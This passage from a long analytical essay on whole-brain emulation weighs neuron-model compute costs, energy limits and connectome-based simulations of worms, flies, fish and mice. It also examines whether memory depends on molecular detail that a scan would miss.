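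This result supports the sceptics less than it seems to. It suggests that a real cortical neuron does the work of a whole artificial network, but that network was larger than it needed to be. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) matched the same simulated cell with a model built around roughly 20 slowly fading memory values. In their smallest version, each dendritic branch just adds up its inputs before the model combines the branches.

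The table compares the fits. The first network's computing requirement is an estimate that assumes two operations per parameter per millisecond. The other figures come from Spieler and colleagues' operation counts. The last column multiplies each figure by 86 billion neurons.

| Model | Parameters | AUC | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for a human brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beniaguev's seven-layer network | About 10 million | 0.991 | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10²¹ |
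| Standard recurrent network (LSTM) | 266,000 | 0.991 | 5 × 10⁸ | 5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Spieler's model | 53,000 | 0.992 | 1 × 10⁸ | 1 × 10¹⁹ |
| Spieler's model with branches | 8,100 | 0.992 | 4 × 10⁷ | 3 × 10¹⁸ |

Better modelling cut the computing required more than 500-fold, equivalent to about 18 years of hardware progress at a two-year doubling time. The smallest version reproduces the output of a level 5 model with roughly the computing that the roadmap lists for level 4. A plain point neuron fitted to the same data reached only 0.912, so the extra complexity is real, but capturing it doesn't take thousands of equations.

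The whole-brain figure is rough. Most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of these are small cells that should take less computing to simulate. But the simulated cell had only 1,278 inputs, and many human neurons have several times as many.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers fitted their networks to a simulation with no learning and almost no chemistry. Their success is good evidence for scale separation between levels 4 and 5, at least in this type of cell, but it provides no evidence about level 6 and beyond. The inputs were also random, and nobody can record all of a living neuron's inputs to check the result directly.

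Researchers have since begun joining such neurons into networks. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) varies the complexity of each neuron separately from the number of neurons. It reports that how much a network benefits from one way of distributing sensory inputs among its neurons depends on how complex each neuron is. If that holds in brains, an accurate wiring diagram will be less useful when the emulation oversimplifies the neurons.

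### Carlsmith's estimate

The best-known estimate of the brain's computing power comes from Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods:

- Work out the cost of modelling the brain's mechanisms, much as in the hand estimate above.
- Find artificial systems that do the job of one part of the brain, such as the retina, and scale up.
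- Use the brain's energy supply to limit how much computing it can be doing.

He also briefly considered estimates based on communication within the brain. He found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible, thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at less than 10%.

Carlsmith estimated how much computing a machine would need to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software. Such a machine could work in an entirely different way, whereas an emulation has to reproduce the brain's own causal processes. His numbers are often quoted as the computing needed to simulate a brain, but for forecasts that rely on emulation they are closer to a minimum.

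Later work on single neurons implies higher computing requirements. Beniaguev's network implies about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for a whole brain, just past the level Carlsmith thought unlikely. Spieler's smallest model lowers that to 3 × 10¹⁸, which is still 30 times the top of Carlsmith's plausible range. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues called the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" because nobody knows which level of biological detail is necessary.

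The energy method also bears on how much detail matters. At the Landauer limit of about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit, a brain running on about 20 watts can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Simulating its molecules would take 10⁴³ operations a second, so nearly all of those operations would presumably simulate molecular movements that the brain isn't using to compute. Carlsmith didn't consider the method conclusive, and it doesn't show which movements a model can safely ignore.

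He noticed that experts often disagree because they start from different default assumptions. Some start with a simple model that has had some success and ask for evidence that it needs more detail. Others assume that all the biology matters until somebody shows that a simplification loses nothing. Because the evidence is so thin, their default largely decides their answer, and a sceptic who demands proof that chemistry is irrelevant won't get it any time soon.

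### When does delay become impossibility?

On paper, today's largest machines already meet the roadmap's figure for level 4. The table gives the delay for each finer level, calculated as doubling time × log₂(extra computing). A doubling time of 16 months matches the long-run growth in supercomputer arithmetic per dollar.

| Finest level needed | Computing compared with level 4 | Doubling every 16 months | Doubling every two years | Doubling every four years |
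|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (one level down) | 10,000 times | 18 years | 27 years | 53 years |
| 6 (two levels down) | 10 million times | 31 years | 47 years | 93 years |
| 8 (four levels down) | 1 billion times | 40 years | 60 years | 120 years |
| 9 (five levels down) | 1 trillion times | 53 years | 80 years | 159 years |
| 10 (six levels down) | 10²⁵ times | 111 years | 166 years | 332 years |

The first row may be far too pessimistic. If something like Spieler's smallest model is good enough, moving to level 5 takes about three more years at a two-year doubling time. Even a 27-year wait might not delay an emulation, since scanning a human brain could easily take that long.

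The lower rows are too optimistic, because they assume that computing can keep doubling for a century or more. Energy limits will probably stop it sooner. The largest AI data centre performs roughly 7 × 10²⁰ low-precision operations a second on 1.1 gigawatts, which is 1.6 × 10⁻¹² joules per operation. If each operation has to erase about a thousand bits, Landauer's principle sets a minimum of 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per operation, so energy efficiency can double only about 19 more times.

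| Level | Power in real time with today's chips | Power at the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 gigawatts | 30 kilowatts |
| 6 | 16,000 gigawatts | 30 megawatts |
| 8 | 1.6 million gigawatts | 3 gigawatts |
| 9 | 1.6 billion gigawatts | 3,000 gigawatts |
| 10 | 1.6 × 10²² gigawatts | 3 × 10¹⁶ gigawatts |

A real-time emulation at level 9 would use most of the world's 3,500 gigawatts of electricity even on perfect hardware, so needing this much detail would make emulation practically impossible rather than only delay it. Sandberg's 2014 model, which ignored the price of energy, put this limit at a higher level.

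The boundary could also come sooner. If chips stall at 1,000 times less efficient than the Landauer limit allows, level 8 would need 3,000 gigawatts and level 6 would need 30. A sceptic could therefore make a strong case by showing that the brain's chemistry matters and that chips will stall early, without having to show that single molecules matter.

Running the emulation slowly would allow more biological detail for the same power. At a thousandth of normal speed, level 9 would need only 3 gigawatts at the Landauer limit, but an emulation that had to grow up would take 18,000 years to reach adulthood. Level 10 would need too much power even if slowed down. Computers that avoid erasing bits could in principle use less energy than the Landauer limit, but nobody has built a large one.

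Few people propose emulating a brain molecule by molecule. Zanichelli and colleagues report that simulations of individual atoms usually cover nanoseconds or less, and at most a few microseconds, while an ion channel can take milliseconds to open. They expect such simulations to help indirectly, by supplying numbers for coarser models. To show that level 9 or 10 is necessary, a sceptic would have to find behaviour that depends on where particular molecules are and that a model using averages or random values could not reproduce.

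Sandberg and Bostrom suggest looking for it by modelling a small piece of tissue as finely as possible, then removing detail step by step and noting when the model's behaviour changes. Spieler and colleagues have in effect done this for the electrical behaviour of one cell. The same test for a cell's chemistry would need a reliable chemical model to start from, and modellers don't yet have the measurements to build one.

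## How well do models built from wiring diagrams reproduce real animals?

Small animals offer a more direct test of how much detail an emulation needs. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams for a worm and a fly, so they can simulate simple neurons connected by the real wiring and compare the model with a living animal. A good match would suggest that finer detail matters little, but a poor match is harder to interpret because the model could be too coarse or have the wrong parameter values.

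### Why nobody has emulated the worm

Biologists mapped the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* forty years ago, but they still don't generally accept any emulation of it, which seems to reflect badly on brain emulation.

The famous early map of the worm's wiring was incomplete. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, published in 2011, describes a major gap in the wiring data for the ventral cord, which runs along the worm's underside. Earlier attempts to fill the gap relied on the unjustified assumption that several well-mapped neurons were representative of others.

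Even with a complete map, modellers have to work out whether each connection excites or inhibits. Gene activity provides clues, but they can mislead. For example, the worm neuron AFD makes the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with one chemical, but excites it by releasing another. Most worm neurons also don't fire spikes, so a point neuron with a firing threshold is the wrong model for them.

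For most of the past forty years, nobody could check a model against the whole nervous system. In 2021 a team led by Eviatar Yemini published a colour-coded map that lets researchers identify individual neurons in recordings. According to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, comparisons of these recordings with the wiring diagram then found no correlation, and an independent team replicated the result a year later.

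Those comparisons covered only neurons that happened to be active. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, instead activated one neuron every 30 seconds and recorded the others. They held the worms still and had engineered their neurons to respond to light and to glow when active. Their combined data from 113 worms covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%, a signal reliably got from one neuron to the other by some route.

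The researchers compared these measurements with a model that took synaptic strengths from the wiring diagram, signs from gene activity, and timing from common assumptions. Pairs with strong predicted responses tended to have stronger measured ones. But R², which is 1 for a perfect model, was below zero, meaning the model did worse than predicting the average response for every pair. When the researchers fitted the strengths and signs to the measurements without adding connections, the match improved but was still poor.

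Part of the reason is that neurons also release chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid to cells they share no synapse with, and wiring diagrams don't show these links. The wiring predicted responses somewhat better in mutant worms that lack much of this signalling. The researchers found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only this way, and some of these signals take effect in under a second. Such signals may matter less in mammals, because chemicals take longer to drift across a larger brain.

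A later preprint from the same laboratory is more encouraging. The Transmitter reports that Matthew Creamer and others trained a model on part of the atlas data, allowed signals to travel only along real connections, and used the model to infer the rest of the data. It captured responses even between neurons that share no synapse, through indirect routes. The model performed poorly when they scrambled the wiring or removed the wiring constraint.

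So the wiring diagram contained a lot of information about function, but researchers needed measurements from living worms to extract it. Randi and colleagues had also fitted their model to measurements, so the improvement presumably comes partly from a better account of how signals travel and feed back. How much signalling happens outside synapses is still unclear. Creamer thinks such signalling may be very important for individual connections, even if it accounts for little of the total.

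Both experiments also averaged over differences that an emulation would have to reproduce. Genetically identical worms often responded differently to the same stimulation. *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans* found, in recordings of more than 60 freely moving worms, that about 30% of neurons change how they encode behaviour when the animal's internal state changes. The worms in the atlas were immobilised, and even when free they moved at most at a fifth of normal speed.

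BAAIWorm, published in December 2024, is a much more detailed model. The National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* describes neurons with many compartments, a soft body with 96 muscles and a simulated fluid to swim in. The team adjusted connection strengths and delays until the neurons matched recorded electrical properties. The virtual worm senses food and moves through the fluid, and disrupting its synapses changes how it moves. The centre gives no score for how closely this matches a real worm, and the sensory input is simplified.

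BAAIWorm works at roughly level 5 on Sandberg and Bostrom's scale, one level finer than the fly models below. The extra detail has not settled whether it works like a real worm, because many sets of connection strengths and delays might produce similar wriggling. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) argues that a whole-worm model would need several kinds of experiment on the same animal, repeated on many animals. The tools for this are recent, which better explains the forty-year wait than an unknown property of worms would.

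### Flies that feed and groom

Flies have given simple models their best results. Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the adult fly brain with about 140,000 point neurons and 50 million synapses. Each neuron has a voltage that leaks back towards its resting value. When one neuron fires, it changes the voltage of a neuron that it contacts by

change = sign × number of synapses × a constant.

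The sign is +1 or −1, depending on which neurotransmitter software infers from the microscope images. The model has no hormones and no learning.

Even so, activating the model's sugar-tasting neurons makes its feeding neurons fire, and activating the touch-sensitive neurons in its antennae makes its grooming neurons fire. According to an announcement reposted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, the model predicts motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. That figure can only apply to the few behaviours the model covers, such as feeding and grooming.

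The formula also relies on neurotransmitters inferred by software. These inferences are sometimes wrong, which can reverse a connection's effect. The formula assumes that synaptic strength rises in proportion to the number of synapses, which is probably untrue. *Connectomes*, a review article, argues that point-neuron models of this kind can predict the activity of populations of neurons but not of single cells.

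Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, replaced some of the guesses with training. They modelled tens of thousands of neurons, of 64 cell types, in the part of the visual system that detects motion. The wiring diagram fixed which cells connect, and they trained the unknown values until the network could detect motion, assuming the circuit evolved to do this.

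The researchers did not fit the model to recordings from flies. Janelia's *Researchers combine the power of AI and the connectome* (2024) reports that it predicts the activity of individual neurons without any measurements from a living brain. According to *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, the predictions were accurate across dozens of experimental conditions. However, The Transmitter reports that some cells in the fly's visual system respond differently from what the wiring predicts.

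This is impressive, but the method depends on knowing what the circuit is for. Motion detection is easy to state as a training task, but nobody can state one for most of the human cortex. Lappalainen and colleagues also found that the method is more likely to work when neurons have few connections relative to the number possible. This is encouraging for larger brains, since such sparse wiring is common across species.

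### What Eon's fly did and what its programmers added

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to clean its antennae and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports the company's claim that it had connected a complete brain emulation to a body. The company's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest.

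The simulated fly combines Shiu's brain model, the visual model by Lappalainen and colleagues, and a published body model with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes sensory signals to the brain model, reads the activity of a few neurons, moves the body and updates what the fly senses. The table lists the parts separately.

| Task | What the wiring contributed | What programmers added |
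|---|---|---|
| Taste and touch | Paths from sensory neurons to neurons for feeding and grooming | Which neurons virtual food and dust activate, and how strongly |
| Vision | Connections in the visual model | Training for that model and a link to the brain model; vision barely affects behaviour so far |
| Turning and speed | Activity of a few neurons that carry commands from the brain | How much that activity changes the body's turning and speed |
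| Leg movements | Nothing directly | Controllers trained to imitate walking flies |

A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain, and they work in groups. Eon uses a handful of them as controls and leaves out the nerve cord, where many local circuits control movement. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a map, published in June 2026, that challenges the idea that behaviour is centrally controlled.

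Realistic walking is poor evidence that a brain model is right. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed this in *The digital sphinx* by connecting a worm's wiring to a simulated fly body. They randomly linked the body's 148 sensors to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, then trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's six legs. The simulated body walked very much like a real fly, although worms have no legs. They expect that a randomly wired network would have done equally well, because all the learning happened in the artificial network.

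Srinivas Turaga, a co-author of the visual model, applied the same criticism to Eon. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, he said that any random network attached in this way might produce a walking fly, and that Eon hadn't published enough to show that its model was better. Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, partly agreed. He said it was fair to say that the fly "is not a full blown copy" and suggested calling it a "digital twin" or "embodied model".

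The criticism is right about the walking and less clearly right about the rest. The sphinx had a flexible trained network between its brain and its legs, whereas Eon says it chose the links between command neurons and movements by hand. With scrambled wiring, Eon's fly would probably still take normal steps, but there is no obvious reason why sugar would still activate its feeding neurons. Eon could settle the matter by running this test and publishing how often the fly still feeds, grooms and turns correctly.

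Hobbyists have taken such models further, with less biological detail. After the male fly map came out in September 2026, Alex Wormuth connected a simulation of the whole network to the video game DOOM. According to ilSoftware.it, the program converts brightness and colour into signals for visual neurons, and the activity of chosen cells into moving, turning and shooting. When the player takes damage, the program sends a signal to two dopamine cells, to test whether the network can learn to play better.

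Flies have no neurons for firing a shotgun, so the developer had to choose which cells would do it. Other projects connected the map to Super Mario 64 and Minecraft. These projects show how easily people can now run a network of this size, but they aren't evidence of emulation, because there is no correct fly behaviour in these games to compare the results with.

### Predicting activity in fish and mice

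Zebrafish larvae are transparent, so researchers can film nearly the whole brain while the fish is awake. Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025), in *ZAPBench*, turned one such film into a public test. For two hours, a larva with its head held still watched moving patterns and flashes while a microscope recorded 71,721 neurons, taking one image of the brain about every 0.9 seconds. A model receives either 4 or 256 images and has to predict the next 32, about half a minute of activity. Its score is the average absolute error:

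error = (1/N) × Σ |predicted activity − recorded activity|,

where N is the number of neurons.

The trained models were compared with two simple methods. One predicts that each neuron will stay at its recent average, and the other uses the neuron's average response when the fish saw the same thing before. The trained models mostly beat both. But when they started from only four images, just 53 of 120 runs beat the second method at predicting activity half a minute ahead. At that range, a neuron's average past response to what the fish was seeing was often as good a predictor as a trained model.

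The models that work on each neuron's recorded activity also did not clearly benefit from using information about the other neurons. This is more likely to result from the recording method than from wiring hardly mattering in brains. A signal can cross many synapses in 0.9 seconds, so the recording misses most of the signals between cells. The models' errors also clustered, and tended to be larger in the pallium, a region that probably helps with learning and memory.

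The researchers later scanned the same fish's brain with an electron microscope, but they were still proofreading the map in 2025 and couldn't test whether wiring improves the predictions. Zanichelli and colleagues mention some evidence from a smaller circuit, one that controls a zebrafish's eyes, where a simulation built from wiring data accurately predicted activity.

The evidence from mice is more limited. Lueckmann and colleagues note that Sensorium, a competition to predict mouse brain activity, covers less than 0.1% of the animal's neurons. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, by Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues, compares ordinary artificial networks with networks that obey some biological rules. The journal's reviewers concluded that such rules help a model predict what happens under new conditions, such as when an experimenter switches neurons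 on or off with light. But the rules did not come from a measured wiring diagram.

*Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* also describes networks whose starting weights and layout reflect the mapped cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. These networks outperformed unconstrained ones on decision-making tasks. That suggests the wiring is useful for computing, but it doesn't show that the networks make decisions as a mouse does. Some of the wiring may be unused, since mice appear to have many synapses that transmit no signals.

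### Many settings fit the same data

Suppose neuron A excites neuron B, and B's response is

response = g × w × A's activity,

where w is the strength of the synapse and g is how excitable B is. Someone who records both neurons can work out g × w, but not g or w alone. A model with g = 2 and w = 1 fits exactly as well as one with g = 1 and w = 2. If learning then adds 1 to w, the first model's response doubles, from 2 to 4 times A's activity, while the second's rises only from 2 to 3. Two models that agree on every recording can therefore disagree as soon as the animal learns something.

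This is the identification problem, and real networks have it on a huge scale. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied it with pairs of artificial networks. The teacher network stands in for the brain. The student network has the same wiring but different values for its neurons and synapses, and the researchers train it to reproduce the teacher's activity. They report that knowing the wiring is often not enough to determine a network's activity, even when they also know the task it performs.

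The wiring diagram still rules out most possible direct effects between neurons. A fly's 140,000 neurons form about 20 billion ordered pairs, and at most 50 million of these are connected in Shiu's model, so the diagram excludes at least 99.7% of them. If cells of the same type behave alike, the number of unknowns falls much further. The visual model has 64 cell types, so it needs at most 64 × 64, or 4,096, connection strengths between types, however many cells there are. That assumption is reasonable for a fly's motion detectors but doubtful for neurons that store an individual's memories, because differences between similar cells may be what stores them.

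The amount of ambiguity also depends on how exact the model has to be. *ApproxBrain* (2026) searched a simulated circuit for the smallest groups of neurons that could still do its task. It found only one such group with an error tolerance of 0.05, but at least three with a tolerance of 0.10, each with 148 or 149 neurons. Removing one particular neuron left the circuit unable to do the task, but putting a different neuron in its place restored most of the performance.

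This partly helps the argument for a latest date. That argument needs only a generic human mind, so it doesn't matter which of several solutions a project finds, as long as they all think and learn. The danger is that a model could fit every recording but fail in situations the recordings didn't cover.

### How many neurons must someone record?

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that, in their artificial networks, recording a small subset of neurons can remove the ambiguity left by the wiring. The model then also reproduces the activity of unrecorded neurons. Their theory can help experimenters choose which neurons to record first.

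Arani (2019), in *Reverse engineering neural networks from many partial recordings*, tried to reconstruct an artificial network that recognises handwritten digits from recordings of its units, without a wiring diagram. This worked with far fewer units than the whole network, provided that enough of them were recorded together. Many separate recordings of small random groups also worked surprisingly well. Arani still concluded that researchers would have to record many more neurons than they did at the time to reconstruct real brains.

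Researchers often guess how many neurons must be sampled by estimating the number of independent patterns in a brain's activity. If the activity of different neurons mostly rises and falls together, a sample of them contains most of the information. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) estimates about 30 patterns in the worm, hundreds in zebrafish and between 10,000 and a million in mice. If the required sample grows in line with the number of patterns, it might range from far less than 1% of a mouse's 70 million neurons to more than 1%.

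I don't think forecasters should put much weight on that range, because the count rises as researchers record more neurons and the mouse figures are extrapolations. *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings* (2026) found that randomly connected networks produce about as many patterns as researchers observe in experiments, once the analysis accounts for short recordings. A model can therefore produce the right number of patterns even if its mechanism is wrong.

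Actual recordings fall short even of the small brains. The coverage figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues' survey of September 2025.

| Animal | Largest share recorded at once | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Worm | About 50% of neurons | Slow signals; animals often held still |
| Zebrafish larva | About 80% of the brain | Too slow to show single spikes across the brain |
| Fly | Tens of thousands of neurons | Too slow for many spikes |
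| Mouse | About 1 million neurons, or roughly 1% | Mostly the cortex |
| Human | Tiny samples | Only in clinical settings |

Nobody seems to have recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-spike resolution yet. The atlas by Randi and colleagues covers 186 of the worm's 188 head neurons, but only by combining recordings from many worms. Voltage imaging, in which neurons glow according to their voltage, is the best hope for a faster method. It has recorded tens of thousands of neurons in zebrafish at close to the necessary speed, but only briefly.

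A large mammal's brain is opaque, and physical limits may permanently cap how many of its neurons researchers can record, so a human emulation would depend on rules learned from smaller animals. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues, 2024) proposes starting by perturbing neurons in living flies and using the wiring diagram to help estimate how strongly each neuron affects the others.

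### Is this a fourth objection?

The fly results give some support to the view that emulation needs little biological detail. Shiu's model treats 140,000 varied neurons as copies of the same simple unit, and it still connects sugar to feeding and dust to grooming. If behaviour depended delicately on the chemistry inside each neuron, a model this crude should have failed. The worm model needs the true wiring, and the visual model did not need to be fitted to recordings. Both suggest that wiring is a large part of the information an emulation needs.

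A sceptic can reply that feeding and grooming are the easiest cases. Biologists had already spent decades finding many of the neurons involved, and the responses are short, stereotyped and run along fairly direct paths, so errors have little room to build up. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets three steps in a row right 86% of the time, but thirty steps only 21%. Real brains correct some errors along the way, though a model with the wrong parameter values may not.

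Sceptics have the stronger argument about anything resembling human thought. No one has shown that any of the models changes its behaviour with hunger, retains memories from one day to the next or learns as the animal does. But modellers left out most of these abilities, so their absence doesn't show that point neurons can't produce them. A more informative test would be whether a fly model learns to avoid an odour, predicts how new flies will behave when hungry or fed, and stops working when its wiring is scrambled.

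The difficulty of reading function from structure is a separate objection from the other three, although it is easy to confuse with the one about biological detail. An emulation project lacks data if its scan failed to capture the proteins that set a synapse's strength. Even a scan that captured all of them would not be enough if nobody knew the rule for inferring the synapse's strength from them.

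We have good reason to distrust any predicted date for brain emulation while the rules governing how neurons behave are still missing. It took 37 years to get from the worm's wiring diagram to an atlas of its signals, and no doubling time would have predicted that. Sandberg's wide spread of 30 years for the neuroscience in his model therefore looks sensible. Rules from worms and flies may also fail in human neurons, in which case researchers would have to go back to studying mice and living human tissue from surgery.

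These results are a much weaker reason to think that emulation will never work. Researchers can measure structure and activity in the same small animal, look for a rule that links them, and test it on the next animal. The worm results improved within a few years of the first suitable data. The obstacle would be permanent only if the important values varied from cell to cell in ways that left no trace a scan could capture. It would then be the same as the objection about biological detail. Such hidden differences seem most likely in memory.

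## Do learning and memory depend on molecules that a scan would miss?

People can remember things for decades, although most of the proteins at their synapses last only days. Some pattern must survive while the molecules that form it are replaced. If microscopes cannot detect that pattern, even an accurate wiring diagram will leave it out.

An emulation that could not learn would not support a latest date for human-level AI. Losing the scanned person's memories would matter less, because it would only make the emulation a poor copy of that person.

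### The chemistry that a wiring diagram leaves out

Neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin often act across large parts of the brain. In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum uses them to argue that emulation is much further away than its supporters think. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Emulation seems feasible because it requires copying the brain's wiring, without understanding everything else about the brain.
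2. Wiring diagrams leave out neuromodulators and hormones.
3. These chemicals affect moods, motives and behaviour.
4. An emulation therefore needs detail from below the level of the neuron, perhaps far below it.
5. Finer detail means more to scan and more to understand, and copying a brain molecule by molecule is not feasible.

Good evidence supports the second and third steps. Drugs can quickly make people sleepy, calm or excited, or make them hallucinate, probably without changing any connections. In the worm, neuromodulators affect every neuron and synapse. They can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts, or silence a whole circuit.

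Mandelbaum adds that leaving out this chemistry could make an emulation useless. A billion human-level minds will solve a problem only if they want to work on it, and on many theories a system without desires can't have beliefs either. Part of this argument is about consciousness, but the practical worry is that an emulation with no working substitute for dopamine might never do anything.

This is a strong argument against emulating a brain from its wiring alone, but few proponents plan to do that. The economist Robin Hanson writes in *Reply to Jones on Ems* that most people who think emulation is possible expect scans to record a good deal of chemistry as well as shape.

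The claim that an emulation must model single molecules is harder to defend than the claim that it must model neuromodulators. A pill changes the brain's chemistry without targeting particular synapses, yet its effects are fairly predictable, which suggests that a model could track concentrations rather than individual molecules. Receptors vary from cell to cell, but if describing them took 100 extra values per neuron, the total would be 8.6 trillion, less than a tenth of the number of synapses. The difficulty is getting those values from a scan.

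Models also usually leave out astrocytes, cells that wrap around synapses. In 2025 a team led by Thomas Papouin reported that noradrenaline, another neuromodulator, weakens synapses in the mouse hippocampus by acting on astrocytes. The effect persisted when neurons lacked receptors for noradrenaline, but disappeared when astrocytes lacked them. The same year, a team including Misha Ahrens found that astrocytes help make young zebrafish give up when swimming doesn't move them forward. An emulation may therefore need astrocytes to respond properly to noradrenaline. Adding these cells would be much less demanding than adding molecules, and the signals involved are slow and fairly diffuse.

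### Does a brain compute with single molecules?

Richard Jones makes the more radical claim in *Your mind will not be uploaded* that the basic unit of information processing in living things is the molecule. Engineers can ignore the atoms in a phone's processor because they designed it with separate levels, but nobody designed the brain, so Jones sees no reason to expect separate levels there. Signals in the brain also continually alter the physical parts that carry them, as when learning changes a synapse.

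Jones then points out that proteins carry out every step of neural signalling. Ion channels change shape when the voltage changes, other proteins trigger the release of neurotransmitter, and receptors respond when it arrives. A protein can also act as a logic gate if it speeds up a reaction only when certain other chemicals are present. Networks of such proteins let an amoeba, which has no neurons, find food and avoid toxins. He concludes that a true simulation has to work at the molecular scale, and that no foreseeable computer could do this.

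He is right about the proteins, but his conclusion doesn't follow. Phones work by moving electrons, yet engineers can ignore individual electrons. Modellers can likewise ignore individual proteins if averages predict neurons' behaviour well enough, and averages seem to work well for electrical signals.

Hanson replies that people have already emulated some of the brain's input and output systems while ignoring molecules, and that the randomness Jones emphasises is easy to add to a model. This is fair, though sensory systems are an easy case because they don't have to store a lifetime of memories.

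Jones has a better point about learning. The equations for a synapse contain values that differ between synapses and change as the brain works. Unless modellers can infer those values from molecules, they would have to measure each one in a living brain.

Even so, long-term memories can't depend on particular protein molecules. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019) gives half-lives of two to five days for most synaptic proteins. With a half-life of five days, 2^(−30/5), or 1.6%, of the original molecules remain after 30 days, and effectively none remain after a year. A memory that lasts for years must be stored in a pattern that persists as new molecules replace old ones. That pattern could still be chemical, such as the amount of a protein at a synapse, but it probably doesn't depend on the exact position of every molecule.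 DNA is an exception to this turnover because cells keep it for life.

### Can a single cell store a length of time?

The psychologist Randy Gallistel thinks that memories are inside cells. As *Cellular computation and cognition* summarises his view, animals remember facts, such as distances, amounts and locations, while a stronger synapse records only that two things went together. His argument has three premises:

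- Brains store numbers in a form they can use later.
- Changes in synaptic strength cannot store numbers in that form.
- Molecules inside cells can.

The first premise is hard to dispute, but the second is doubtful. Language models store dates and distances in the strengths of connections between simple units, so facts can be stored this way. However, the models may need far more training than an animal does, and brains may work differently.

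Gallistel's best evidence comes from Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum. Each receives input from about 200,000 thin parallel fibres and one climbing fibre. If an animal repeatedly hears a tone a fixed time before something threatens its eye, it learns to blink at the right moment. Certain Purkinje cells control the blink by briefly pausing their firing.

*Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells* (2014) describes an experiment that replaced the tone with direct electrical stimulation of the parallel fibres. The stimulation was steady, so it contained no pattern that could indicate when a cell should pause, but the cells still learned the timing.

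Gallistel, Johansson and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram*, reanalysed recordings of this kind trial by trial. The ferrets' forebrains had no connection to the rest of the brain. In one experiment, the researchers recorded ten cells for up to four hours each, with a trial every 15 seconds. Across the experiments, the second stimulus, a burst in the climbing fibre, came 0.15 to 0.45 seconds after the first began. Trained cells behaved as follows:

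- The pause began and ended at times proportional to the trained interval.
- One volley of incoming spikes was enough to trigger it, and later volleys made no difference.
- Blocking inhibition from neighbouring cells did not prevent it.
- Blocking a receptor called mGlu7, at the synapses between the parallel fibres and the cell, did prevent it.

Gallistel and colleagues conclude that the cell itself times the interval, stores it and reproduces it. If so, a point neuron that can change only the strength of its synapses is the wrong model for a Purkinje cell. *A biochemical mechanism for time-encoding memory formation within individual synapses* (2021) instead models the memory as stored in the chemistry of single synapses, rather than deep inside the cell. *Cerebellar Time and Relative Time*, a review from April 2026, still lists explanations in which networks of other cells supply the timing.

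Even if Gallistel is right, a modeller could give each simulated Purkinje cell a stored interval and a rule for updating it, without knowing which molecule does this in a real cell. *A computational passage-of-time model of the cerebellar Purkinje cell in eyeblink conditioning* already simulates this kind of learning. Copying a trained animal would require reading the interval from each cell, but an emulation that only has to learn could start with no intervals stored.

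### Do memories outlast changes at synapses?

Abraham and colleagues describe an experiment in which mice learned to fear a place where they had been shocked. Researchers then injected a drug that blocks protein production. The mice lost the memory, and the tested synapses lost the strengthening that came with it. But the fear came back when the researchers used light to activate neurons that had been active during the training.

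This is evidence against the theory that memories consist only of stronger synapses, but it isn't necessarily bad for emulation. The laboratory's explanation is that learning creates connections between particular cells, and that strengthening them only makes the memory easier to recall. A wiring diagram would show new connections, but it might not show a change if learning had instead activated existing silent synapses.

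Experiments on the sea slug *Aplysia* are more troubling. After shocks to its tail, the slug reacts more strongly to a light touch. David Glanzman's laboratory disrupted this memory and apparently eliminated the synaptic growth that came with it. Brief training, too weak to create the memory in an untrained slug, then restored it.

The same laboratory later injected RNA from the nervous systems of trained slugs into untrained ones, which reacted more strongly to touch the next day. A drug that prevents DNA methylation, a chemical marking of DNA, blocked the effect. Abraham and colleagues, who include Glanzman, call this the strongest challenge yet to the synaptic theory.

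The RNA experiment may not have transferred a specific memory. The slugs became jumpier in general, perhaps because the RNA made their sensory neurons more excitable. Nobody has shown that an injection can transfer a memory like a route through a maze, and many claims of memory transfer from the 1960s failed to replicate.

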